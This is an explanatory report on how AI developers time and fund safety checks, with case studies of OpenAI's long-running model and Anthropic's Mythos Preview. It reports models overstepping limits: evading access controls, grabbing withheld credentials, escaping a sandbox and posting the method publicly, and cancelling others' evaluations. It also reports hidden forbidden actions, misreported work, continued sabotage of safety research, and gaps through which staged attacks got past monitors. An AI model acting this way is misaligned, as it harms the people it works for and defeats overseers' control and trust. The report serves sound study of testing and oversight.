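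Outside testers can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues tried it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Tests with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Old public conversations therefore have some predictive value, but a company with many users has a large advantage in testing its own models.

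### OpenAI's long-running model

Long tasks are harder to imitate than single replies. They give a model more time to run into obstacles and more chances to respond badly. Suppose each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action. A 20-step test would reveal the problem about 2% of the time, but a 1,000-step job would include at least one harmful action about 63% of the time. Real models are less regular, but a short test can still miss a problem that is common in long tasks.

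OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed in ways its tests had not revealed. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The failures appeared after testing, when OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring.

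When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. This model often kept trying, and it sometimes found a way around controls on what it could reach or do. Safeguards that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to this, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something staff would not have approved. Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview, whose most worrying behaviour appeared during internal work and not in its test suite.

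OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor now follows the whole task and can pause it until the user reviews it.

OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards since.

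The replay is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the failures it knew about. It is weaker evidence about other failures, because the company designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents and published no detection rates. The replay also could not perfectly recreate the original conditions. The weeks of monitored use that followed were probably a better test, because they involved real work on real systems.

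### When use becomes the test

OpenAI draws on such experience to argue for gradual deployment, in which a company gives a model to a few people, learns from what happens, and then widens access. Part of the argument is that nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. In a comment to a US government agency on models with published weights, OpenAI repeated its view that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

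OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Early use also gives society time to adapt.

Critics object that testing a product by releasing it makes customers, and other people who never agreed to take part, bear some of the risk. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* argues that, ideally, companies would keep new products in the lab until they had fully tested them and made them safe. It contrasts this with a Microsoft vice president's statement in 2023 that a company has to get a product out and test it with people.

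If some failures appear only in use, lab tests can't catch them all, so the critics' standard would rule out almost any release. But they are right that companies can use this limit as an excuse for testing too little. After its problem with flattery in GPT-4o, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and that it had used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. A company that has a relevant test but doesn't let a bad result block a launch exposes users to a risk it could have reduced.

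Limiting access reduces harm that depends on the number of users. If a model gives bad medical advice in one conversation in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 conversations will probably hurt nobody, but it will probably also miss the problem. Limiting access protects much less against a model that can break into other systems, because a single session could be enough. Although only OpenAI staff had access to the long-running model, it published its work on a public website against instructions, and people outside the company used that work before OpenAI could take it down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company's pause in August came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox.

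Gradual deployment also depends on small steps. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune (2025) that it works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this would always be practical for OpenAI, since some new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. Deployment simulation has the same weakness, because a large jump in ability makes past use a poorer guide.

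OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls for separate safeguards at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. This is a more defensible form of gradual deployment, provided the sandbox and monitoring work before the model gets real tools. A company can then learn from use while limiting the damage a failure can do.

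A test's realism depends on how testers build it as well as when they run it. For ordinary chat, a developer could replay recent conversations with a post-training checkpoint weeks before launch. This would probably resemble real use more closely than an exam-style test of the finished model just before release. But existing tests cover little of what long-running agents meet in real work, so the most realistic check for them is still closely monitored use, which has to come late and can itself cause harm.

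## One model followed through every stage: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview went through five kinds of safety check on the way from its training tasks to its limited release on 7 April 2026. Each found something, but Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only after its staff had begun using the model for their own work. Anthropic's system card (the technical report published with the model) and alignment risk update describe what the checks found and much of what they missed, but contain far less about what the checks cost.

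### Checks on the tasks and the training

The review of training tasks checked for loopholes and for instructions that didn't match what the scoring rewarded. It led to many repairs, though some faulty tasks got through.

Anthropic also searched for tasks that might teach a model to seek power, for example by rewarding it for gathering resources or influence. An early version of Mythos Preview examined how each task worked and scored it out of 100, giving none more than 18. Staff looked at every task that scored above 5, and at the 0.3% that the model had failed to score, and found nothing concerning. This must have saved a lot of reading, but it's hard to know what a score of 18 means because Anthropic reports no trial of the method on tasks known to be bad. The search also can't have come entirely before training, since an early version of the model did the scoring.

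During training, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts with the method it later used for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized the transcripts and rated the summaries. Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, both for this monitoring and for the scoring of a later audit. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on an AI's ratings, and found few important cases that the AI had missed.

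Anthropic reports that in about 0.2% of training episodes, the model responded to an obstacle by gaining more access to its workspace than the task allowed. In about 0.05%, it tried to get around limits on its internet access to find a shortcut, and about a fifth of those attempts succeeded. In every case researchers saw, the model used the access only to complete its task.

The transcript review therefore caught an early form of the behaviour that later caused trouble in real use. Anthropic was somewhat concerned at the time but couldn't tell how the behaviour would carry over to real work. A more sensitive monitor would not have solved this, because the researchers had already seen the behaviour.

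When Anthropic tested a key part of the monitor on known examples of cheating, it did not reliably detect when a model completed only the graded portion of a task. It also missed a case in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

### The 24-hour gate

Anthropic's staff could previously use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including with coding tools that let it act with little supervision. Mythos Preview's abilities grew so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned version might act against the company from inside its own systems.

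It therefore held back the first usable version for 24 hours. During that time, only a small group of testers had access, and nobody could use the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran roughly a dozen lightweight sets of tests in parallel. Anthropic lists these:

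- a larger version of its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model sets up situations that might provoke another into misbehaving
- the same audit with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning
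- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, with monitors reading the results
- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's root cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which the company's research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. Anthropic mentions no outside reviewer and no preset result that would have stopped the model automatically. A new kind of test may need some room for judgement, but without a stated threshold, it is hard for outsiders to know how bad the results would have had to be to stop the model.

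The team found no evidence that the model had consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test it revealed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of following it.

The tests did give some warnings. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan something without leaving a record. It sometimes misrepresented its work by claiming to have carried out steps it hadn't or by knowingly submitting incorrect proofs. Its competence made these cases harder to spot, though the testers could still detect them.

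The gate delayed wider internal use by a day and took up a team's time, though Anthropic doesn't report how many hours. It gave the company reasonable evidence that the model would not readily attempt the most blatant kinds of sabotage.

Anthropic calls the exercise "a coarse go/no-go check" and says it didn't test the model hard enough on long tasks done by agents, which were its main concern. It gives three reasons:

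1. The AI model that runs the audit finds it hard to fake very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a large number of sessions to see one.
2. Restricting the model to a small group also restricts the variety of work it meets.
3. With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most obvious failures.

The second problem is hard to avoid. A company can't see everything its staff might ask of a model without letting many of them use it, and the gate is meant to postpone that wide use. Replaying a week's prompts partly addressed this, but, as is usual with replays, staff had written those prompts for older models.

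Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to find technical problems. The rehearsal would be useful even if the half-trained model's behaviour predicted little about the finished model, because it would check the test procedure.

### What happened in internal use

Staff got access to the first early version on 24 February. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In several, the model obtained login credentials or other resources that the company had deliberately withheld. It published internal technical material that a staff member had wanted kept private. When another user asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

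In a few cases, the model did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, it came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate.

In one of the best-known incidents, a simulated user in a test told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

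Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. But it admits that it didn't know how risky these early versions were when it first gave staff access. The company had also shared early versions with some outside users, who reported no serious incidents.

Every version of Mythos Preview appeared safer than Opus 4.6 on tests of the model's inclinations, so those tests alone would not have revealed the extra risk, which came from greater ability and wider use. Suppose an old model does something reckless in one task out of 5,000 and a new one does so in one out of 10,000. If staff give the new model four times as many tasks, they will see twice as many incidents, and a more capable model can do more damage in each.

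Anthropic learned of the incidents from staff and from automated monitors that read records of the model's work afterwards. Anthropic describes two main monitors. One reads the model's reasoning and output in all traffic from the most common agent tools. The other also reads the prompts, and covers a quarter of the exchanges in which the model takes an action, plus anything the first monitor flags. Further automated filtering reduces the flags to a manageable number, and researchers examine around 50 records a week.

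The system found several of the most important incidents, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had noticed. It also missed two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. A monitor flagged both, but later filtering kept them from reaching a researcher. In a small trial, Anthropic added five transcripts of staged attacks to a day's traffic, and four got through the filtering.

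An employee of METR spent three weeks looking for ways past the monitors. The best strategy they found avoided detection almost every time. Anthropic thinks the model would be unlikely to find and use such weaknesses without being told about them. If so, the monitors are much better at catching careless misbehaviour than at catching a well-informed attempt to avoid them.

Because the monitors read records afterwards, they can't prevent the first incident. The drawbacks of this check therefore include the lost evaluations and the leaked material, along with the computing power and researchers' time it uses.

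### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs to find with 95% probability. One that occurs twice in a million runs takes about 1.5 million.

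The table applies this to rates Anthropic reports. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task contains many.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access during training | About 0.2% of episodes | 1,500 |
| Trying to get around internet limits during training | About 0.05% of episodes | 6,000 |
| Trying to get around a restriction in internal use | Below 0.01% of completions | At least 30,000 |
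| Clear dishonesty in internal use | Below 0.0002% of completions | At least 1.5 million |
| Clear cover-ups in Claude Code | Below one in a million transcripts | At least 3 million |

The rates from internal use are upper bounds, so the true rates could be much lower and the number of runs needed much higher. The rates also depend on what the monitors detected. In one test, the monitor that reads only the model's reasoning and output flagged 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning. At that detection rate, finding a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take about 42,000 runs.

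The training review was large enough to include the behaviours in the first two rows. In 300,000 transcripts, a behaviour with a rate of 0.05% should appear about 150 times, but one with a rate of two in a million has only a 45% chance of appearing. A day of testing has much less chance of finding it. If the gate had consisted of 10,000 runs resembling ordinary use, it would have had a 63% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and a 2% chance of including the two-in-a-million behaviour.

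More computing power helps only up to a point, because somebody has to find the real cases among the false alarms. Anthropic's monitors flag about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, and filtering removes 95% of the flags from one of them. At those rates, 1.5 million completions would produce 15,000 flags, and 750 would remain after filtering. On average, the 1.5 million completions would contain three real cases.

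Counting completions also overstates how much evidence a long task provides. In internal use, the model was most likely to try to get around a restriction when it lacked access it needed, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. A task with 300 completions in which nothing goes wrong therefore offers almost no opportunity to see this behaviour, and 30,000 completions from 100 such tasks would be a much weaker test than the formula implies.

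Testers can improve their chances of seeing a rare behaviour by creating situations in which it is likely. If a test makes the behaviour 100 times as common, 300 runs are about as likely to reveal it as 30,000 ordinary runs. Deliberately provocative tests like those in the audit depend on this, so the figures for ordinary use don't apply to them directly. But testers first need to know which situations matter, and for Mythos Preview much of that knowledge came from internal use. Testers with a well-built test can therefore miss a rare behaviour in a day and find it easily a month later, when they know which situations to create.

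### What Anthropic could still change

Anthropic adjusted the model's training at several points in the six weeks between first giving staff access and the limited release. It added tasks that penalised reckless actions. Some versions of these tasks began after the model had apparently already misbehaved, to teach it to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making things worse. Anthropic also added technical barriers after the model occasionally used outside services to share confidential material with staff.

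Anthropic reports that, with the final version, it has seen no severe incidents or attempts at deception like the earlier ones. One new test gave the model a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask for guidance. The final version took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs, a lower rate than the early version or any older model tested. In the main audit, researchers compared how reckless each model was with how honestly it described what it had done. They found no cases where the final version was seriously reckless and failed to disclose it fully.

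The improvement is probably real, since it appears in several kinds of test, but its size is hard to judge. Some of the new audit scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved badly. As Anthropic points out, a model that was equally reckless in different situations would look better than it should. In a similar test on real coding sessions, Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used.

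Sample size also limits what Anthropic can conclude from the monitors. The monitors found no clear cover-ups by the final version, but such behaviour had been extremely rare in earlier versions too. Even with a perfect monitor, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts without a case to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in a million.

In one less reassuring test, outside testers gave the model a record in which it appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research, then let it continue from there. An early version carried on with the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When the early version carried on, its actions often didn't match its written reasoning. Neither version started such sabotage on its own, and a model might never encounter this situation in practice.

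The full alignment assessment, including the work done during training, took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Staff generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts and read hundreds or thousands of them. The main audit had about 2,300 sessions based on 1,150 scenarios, and many sessions contained several conversations. In 29% of the audit's transcripts, researchers found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

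Even this large assessment had gaps. Andon Labs, an outside company, found an early version of the model unusually aggressive in a simulated business competition, but Anthropic was unable to give the company the final version to test.

Anthropic has also tested its methods on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. One of these put faults into code, but only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this, but the monitors for internal use detected the harmful behaviour, and the training monitors detected the data used to teach it. An expensive late audit can therefore miss a problem that cheaper monitoring catches during training and internal use.

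The final model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Anthropic told its partners not to use it where such shortcuts could do harm that is hard to reverse. The company also decided against a general release, but mainly because of the model's hacking ability.

### Mythos 5 and later models

Anthropic said it would repeat the 24-hour gate for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside real agent tools. It is unclear whether it did, because neither the system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, nor the one for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a section on such a review.

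This doesn't show that the company dropped the gate. Before publishing the Mythos 5 card, it had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. According to that review, the section covers the model as released and leaves out some problems that staff found and dealt with during development. The section could easily have left out a gate before internal use too.

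Anthropic did change other checks for Mythos 5. It enlarged the main audit to about 2,900 sessions and 1,450 scenarios. It also added 86 scenarios based on real sessions that gave a model particularly good opportunities to work against the company or its safety research. This addresses one weakness of the gate, since the audit now includes more of the situations that arise in internal use.

Internal monitoring showed that Mythos 5 still tried to get around restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This was about as often as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports a comparable rate for Opus 5. Monitoring also showed that several copies of Mythos 5 began shutting down one another's processes in a badly configured experiment, where they had to share a workspace while solving mathematics problems. This would have been difficult to anticipate by testing one copy at a time.

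With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

Checks before internal use matter even more for a model that the company doesn't release, because if assessments are tied to public launches, the model may never be assessed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had developed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

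### How far one company's account can be trusted

Anthropic's account is strong evidence that these checks missed serious behaviour, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. It also shows that a developer can still improve a model substantially after finding a problem in internal use.

The account is much weaker evidence about how well such checks work in general. It covers one model, and nobody knows what would have happened without the gate or with one that lasted a week. Anthropic gives the rates of misbehaviour without saying how many completions they are based on, and it withheld parts of the risk update for security and commercial reasons. Anthropic also cannot report problems that every check missed.

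Readers also have to trust the company's choice of what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleased by how much the company revealed in August, including some alarming information, but his favourable judgement assumed that it hadn't silently left out the worst. Outsiders can examine the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and those of other companies to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, but it does not evaluate the models themselves.

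An investigator with access to the original transcripts can check more. After the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts that include some from outside the period of the incidents. A similar investigation of Mythos Preview's internal use could count the incidents again and look for any that the company's monitors missed.

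## How to divide a limited budget between early and late checks

A developer who can afford both an early and a late check should usually run both. The early check is worth adding if it makes repairs much cheaper or finds faults that the late check would miss. When an undetected fault costs far more than a repair, finding more faults matters much more than cheaper repairs, so the developer mainly needs to know how much the two checks overlap in the faults they find. The developer also shouldn't cut the late check just because a model has passed a weak early one.

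### What an early check adds

Suppose a developer will test the finished model in any case and is deciding whether to test an early version too. The early check helps only if it finds a real fault, which the developer then pays to repair early. Without the early check, the late one might have found the fault, leading to a late repair, or missed it, letting the fault reach users. The benefit of the early check is the average cost of those two outcomes minus the cost of the early repair. From this the developer has to subtract the price of the check and the cost of its false alarms.

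As a formula, the value of the early check is

*p*·*s*ₑ·[*q*·*F*ₗ + (1 − *q*)·*H* − *F*ₑ] − *c*ₑ − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*A*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of a fault | 0.2 |
| *s*ₑ | Chance that the early check finds it | 0.5 |
| *q* | Chance that the late check would catch a fault that the early one catches | 0.8 |
| *F*ₑ | Cost of an early repair | 5 |
| *F*ₗ | Cost of a late repair | 50 |
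| *H* | Harm done by an escape | 1,000 |
| *c*ₑ | Price of the early check | 1 |
| *f* | Chance of a false alarm when there is no fault | 0.1 |
| *A* | Cost of acting on a false alarm | 5 |

The values are illustrative, and costs are in multiples of the early check's price. The chance of finding a fault early is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and each fault found early saves an average of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 − 5 = 235. The early check therefore saves 23.5 on average, or 22.1 after subtracting 1 for its price and 0.4 for false alarms.

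The result depends heavily on two of the values:

| | Late check would catch 80% of what the early one finds | Late check would catch all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late repair costs 50 | 22.1 | 3.1 |
| Late repair costs 5, like an early one | 18.5 | −1.4 |

An early check is worth funding if problems cost more to fix later or if it catches problems the late check would miss. If neither is true, the developer spends money on the check and its false alarms for no benefit.

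In the main example, 19.9 of the 23.5 benefit comes from preventing escapes and 3.6 from cheaper repairs. Even if late repairs cost no more than early ones, the early check is worth running as long as the late check would miss more than about 1.4% of the faults the early one finds. If the late check would miss none of these faults, a late repair has to cost at least 19, nearly four times as much as an early one, for the early check to be worth running. The 2.5-fold rise for requirements faults in the 171 software projects would not be enough, but the 44-fold rise at the avionics company easily would.

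The formula also assumes that the developer repairs everything the late check finds, which may not happen close to a launch. If the developer repairs only half of those faults, a fault caught by the early check would otherwise have had only a 40% chance of being repaired later. The value of the early check then rises from 22.1 to 60.1. A company that expects to be rushed before launch therefore has a strong reason to test early.

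### Why passing an early check is weak evidence

The late check can be valued in the same way. Suppose it costs 20, catches 80% of faults, and is as likely to catch the ones that the early check missed as any others. Leaving out its false alarms, it is worth

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × (1,000 − 50) − 20 = 56

The early check returns more for each unit spent, but the developer would lose more by dropping the late one.

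The late check is still useful for models that pass the early one. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would have a fault. The early check would catch 100 of these and raise false alarms on 80 of the 800 sound models. The other 820 would pass, and 100 of them would still have a fault. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 12%. The late check is worth about 73 for a model that has passed, more than its average of 56, because the average includes models that the developer has already repaired.

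With these costs, the late check is worthwhile unless the chance of a fault is below about 2.6%. A pass on the early check would lower the chance that far only if the check caught about 90% of faults. Few early checks are likely to be that good, because they can't find faults that later training introduces, and early results don't reliably predict how the finished model will behave.

### Why a different check usually adds more than a repeat

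Running a weak check twice catches fewer faults than two independent runs would, unless every fault is equally hard to find, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. If the runs were independent, a check that catches half of all faults would catch 75% in two runs. But a fault that gets past the first run is probably a hard one for that check, so it is more likely than average to get past the second.

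Let *m* be the chance that a check misses a particular fault. This varies from fault to fault, and the chance that two runs both miss a typical fault is the average of *m*². In general,

average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance measures how much the faults differ in difficulty. Suppose the check has a 10% chance of missing each fault in one half and a 90% chance of missing each fault in the other. One run catches 50% of faults overall. Two runs miss (0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 2 = 41%, so they catch 59%, compared with 75% if all faults were equally hard to catch.

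For two different checks, the covariance between their chances of missing each fault replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the checks tend to have trouble with the same faults, and negative if one is strong where the other is weak. If the second check is good at catching exactly the faults that the first usually misses, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% and catch 91%, which is better than independent checks would do. Littlewood and colleagues thought such gains were more plausible for methods of finding faults than for the older idea of having several teams write the same program separately in the hope that their versions won't fail together.

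Overlap also changes what the early and late checks in the main example are worth, even when their sensitivity and cost stay the same. The late check catches 80% of faults overall. If that includes everything the early check finds, it catches only 60% of the rest, and the early check is worth 3.1 and the late one 37. If it instead catches 60% of what the early check finds and all of the rest, the early check is worth 41.1 and the late one 75.

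Anthropic's late audit missed a deliberately sabotaging model that its monitors caught, so at least some of its checks have different blind spots. Companies combine different methods. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour, and explains the limits of each. But different checks can still share a weakness. If the same AI model reads the training transcripts and grades the final audit, both checks may well miss the same problems.

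The number of faults a check finds can also be a poor measure of its value. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method may find many minor faults but barely improve reliability, because a few other faults cause most of the failures. A review that finds a hundred broken training tasks may be less useful than one that finds a single task that teaches the model to hide its mistakes.

### Dividing the budget among many checks

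The developer should spend each additional hour where it will prevent the most loss. In the example with hard and easy faults, running the same check a second time raises the share caught from 50% to 59%, while running the check with opposite strengths instead raises it to 91%. If the two take the same time, the developer should switch. It should keep moving time between checks until the last hour spent on each prevents about the same loss. An equal split between early and late checks would achieve this only by coincidence.

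The rule is simple, but the data it needs are hard to get. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2016) models the costs and benefits of finding software faults and tests which inputs matter most, so that researchers know what to measure. A companion paper, *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), collects average values from published studies for companies that can't measure everything themselves. AI developers have much less data to draw on. Anthropic, for instance, had not measured how effective its review of training tasks was.

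In the two-check example, doubling the price of the early check lowers its value by 1, and doubling the cost of a late repair raises its value by 4. Doubling the share of the early check's findings that the late check would miss, from 20% to 40%, raises its value by 19. This suggests measuring the overlap between the checks first, since a rough estimate of overlap is more useful than a precise estimate of price. One way to estimate overlap is to plant known faults in several models and run both checks on all of them.

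Order matters too when a failed test would end the project. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, says tests should run in increasing order of cost divided by chance of failure. Three researchers found this rule independently in the 1960s, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021). Suppose a biology test costs 2 and has a 5% chance of stopping the project, while a hacking test costs 10 and has a 50% chance. The ratios are 40 and 20, so the hacking test should come first even though it costs five times as much. The average cost is then 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11, compared with 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5 in the other order.

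The rule assumes the results are independent. If they aren't, the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best order. Ünlüyurt describes a fast method whose average cost is at most four times the minimum. The rule also assumes the tests can run in any order, but a developer can't test the finished agent before it exists.

The least realistic assumption for AI is that a failed test ends the project, because developers usually repair the model and carry on. Since they then run all the tests anyway, it makes more sense to start with those that find the faults whose repair costs rise fastest. The rule also leaves out how long tests take. Running tests in parallel, as Anthropic did in its 24-hour gate, wastes some testing if an early result would have stopped the model, but it can save days.

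### Inspecting everything or nothing

Factories face a similar choice when they decide whether to inspect the parts they buy on arrival or wait to see which finished products fail. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming concluded that, under certain conditions, a factory should inspect either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product because of a bad part. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the share of bad parts is below *k*₁ ÷ *k*₂, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if it is above. Inspecting half the parts is never the best choice, because each inspection costs the same and saves the same on average.

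In one of Deming's examples, a company tested every circuit it put into its televisions. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a finished television cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and with 60 circuits in each television, the company wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking every transaction would save money if more than one in 2,000 was wrong. One in 1,000 was, so the store should have checked them all.

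The rule makes four assumptions:

1. The factory is considering only one type of part.
2. It will test the finished product anyway.
3. A product with a bad part always fails that test, and a product with a good part always passes.
4. The factory has spare parts to replace the bad ones.

The third assumption, that the late check misses nothing (*q* = 1 in the two-check model), is the least safe for AI. If the early inspection is also perfect, the formula reduces to Deming's rule. With the costs in the main example, early inspection would then be worthwhile if more than 2.2% of the parts were bad. But if the late check misses a fifth of the faults, the threshold drops to 0.4%. A developer who applied Deming's rule without allowing for the faults that the late check misses would inspect too little.

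Training tasks are probably the closest thing in AI to bought parts. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged tasks at a rate of just over 10%. At that rate, under Deming's rule, it is worth reviewing every task unless a review costs more than a tenth of what it would save on a late repair.

The rule also depends on the share of bad parts being stable, so a factory that stops full inspection still has to sample enough parts to confirm this. Stability can be hard to achieve. Papadakis, who worked on inspection technology in manufacturing, studied several factory cases in which full inspection saved money. The aim was to improve the process until inspection could stop, but in several cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A company that keeps inventing new kinds of training task probably has an even less stable fault rate. It may also have too few reviewers to read everything, in which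 case it has to choose the riskiest tasks to review.

### Searching for one thing

Sometimes a developer has already seen a problem and wants to find its cause. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this task. A searcher faces several closed boxes, can pay to open any of them, and keeps only the best prize found. Each box has a "reservation price", the guaranteed prize that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. The searcher should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

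If a box costs *c* to open and contains a prize *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, then, ignoring delay, its reservation price is *R* − *c* ÷ *p*. When every box might contain the same prize, the searcher should start with the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A developer looking for the training task that caused a model's bad habit could apply this rule directly.

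When the prizes differ, it can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the company can stop, and if it fails, alpha is still available. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) attributes such cases to the information that opening the first box provides about what to do next.

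A test that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be worth running first if success would end the search. But a developer who wants to find all of a model's faults has to keep searching after finding one, so the main reason for running that test first no longer applies.

Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the company could try only one technology, alpha would be the better choice, so a tight deadline can reverse the order. If the boxes' contents are related, the searcher learns something about the others by opening one, and the best strategy can become very complicated. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped another assumption by letting the searcher take a box without opening it, and found that both the order and the stopping point could change. AI companies have this option too, since they can release a model without running a particular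 check.

Weitzman's formula can also include the risk that a search ends in a catastrophe that wipes out the rewards. This risk lowers a box's reservation price. Monitored use of a powerful agent carries such a risk, which is a reason to try the safer checks first even when they are less informative.

### The test pyramid

Many software teams divide their testing effort according to the "test pyramid", which Mike Cohn popularised in a 2009 book. It has many unit tests at the base, fewer integration tests above them, and a few slow tests of the whole system at the top.

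Running many small tests and only a few tests of the whole system makes sense if small tests are fast and cheap, most faults lie within a single piece, and programmers can tell from a failed test where to look. Whole-system tests might catch many of the same faults, so much of the benefit of small tests comes from quicker repair. The few whole-system tests are for faults that appear only when the pieces work together.

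A trained model is a poor fit for the pyramid because it has no small pieces that testers can check separately and then trust in combination. Short questions to the model aren't equivalent to unit tests, because even a thousand correct answers don't establish that it will behave well during a long task. The pyramid suits the software around the model much better, because engineers can separately test each training task's workspace and scoring program, as well as the filters and permissions in the final product. A developer could reasonably run many small automated tests on these parts and still spend heavily on long tests of the complete agent.

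### What monitoring costs

Few companies publish the price of a safety check, but OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the workloads it covers. The figure varies a good deal between training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost.

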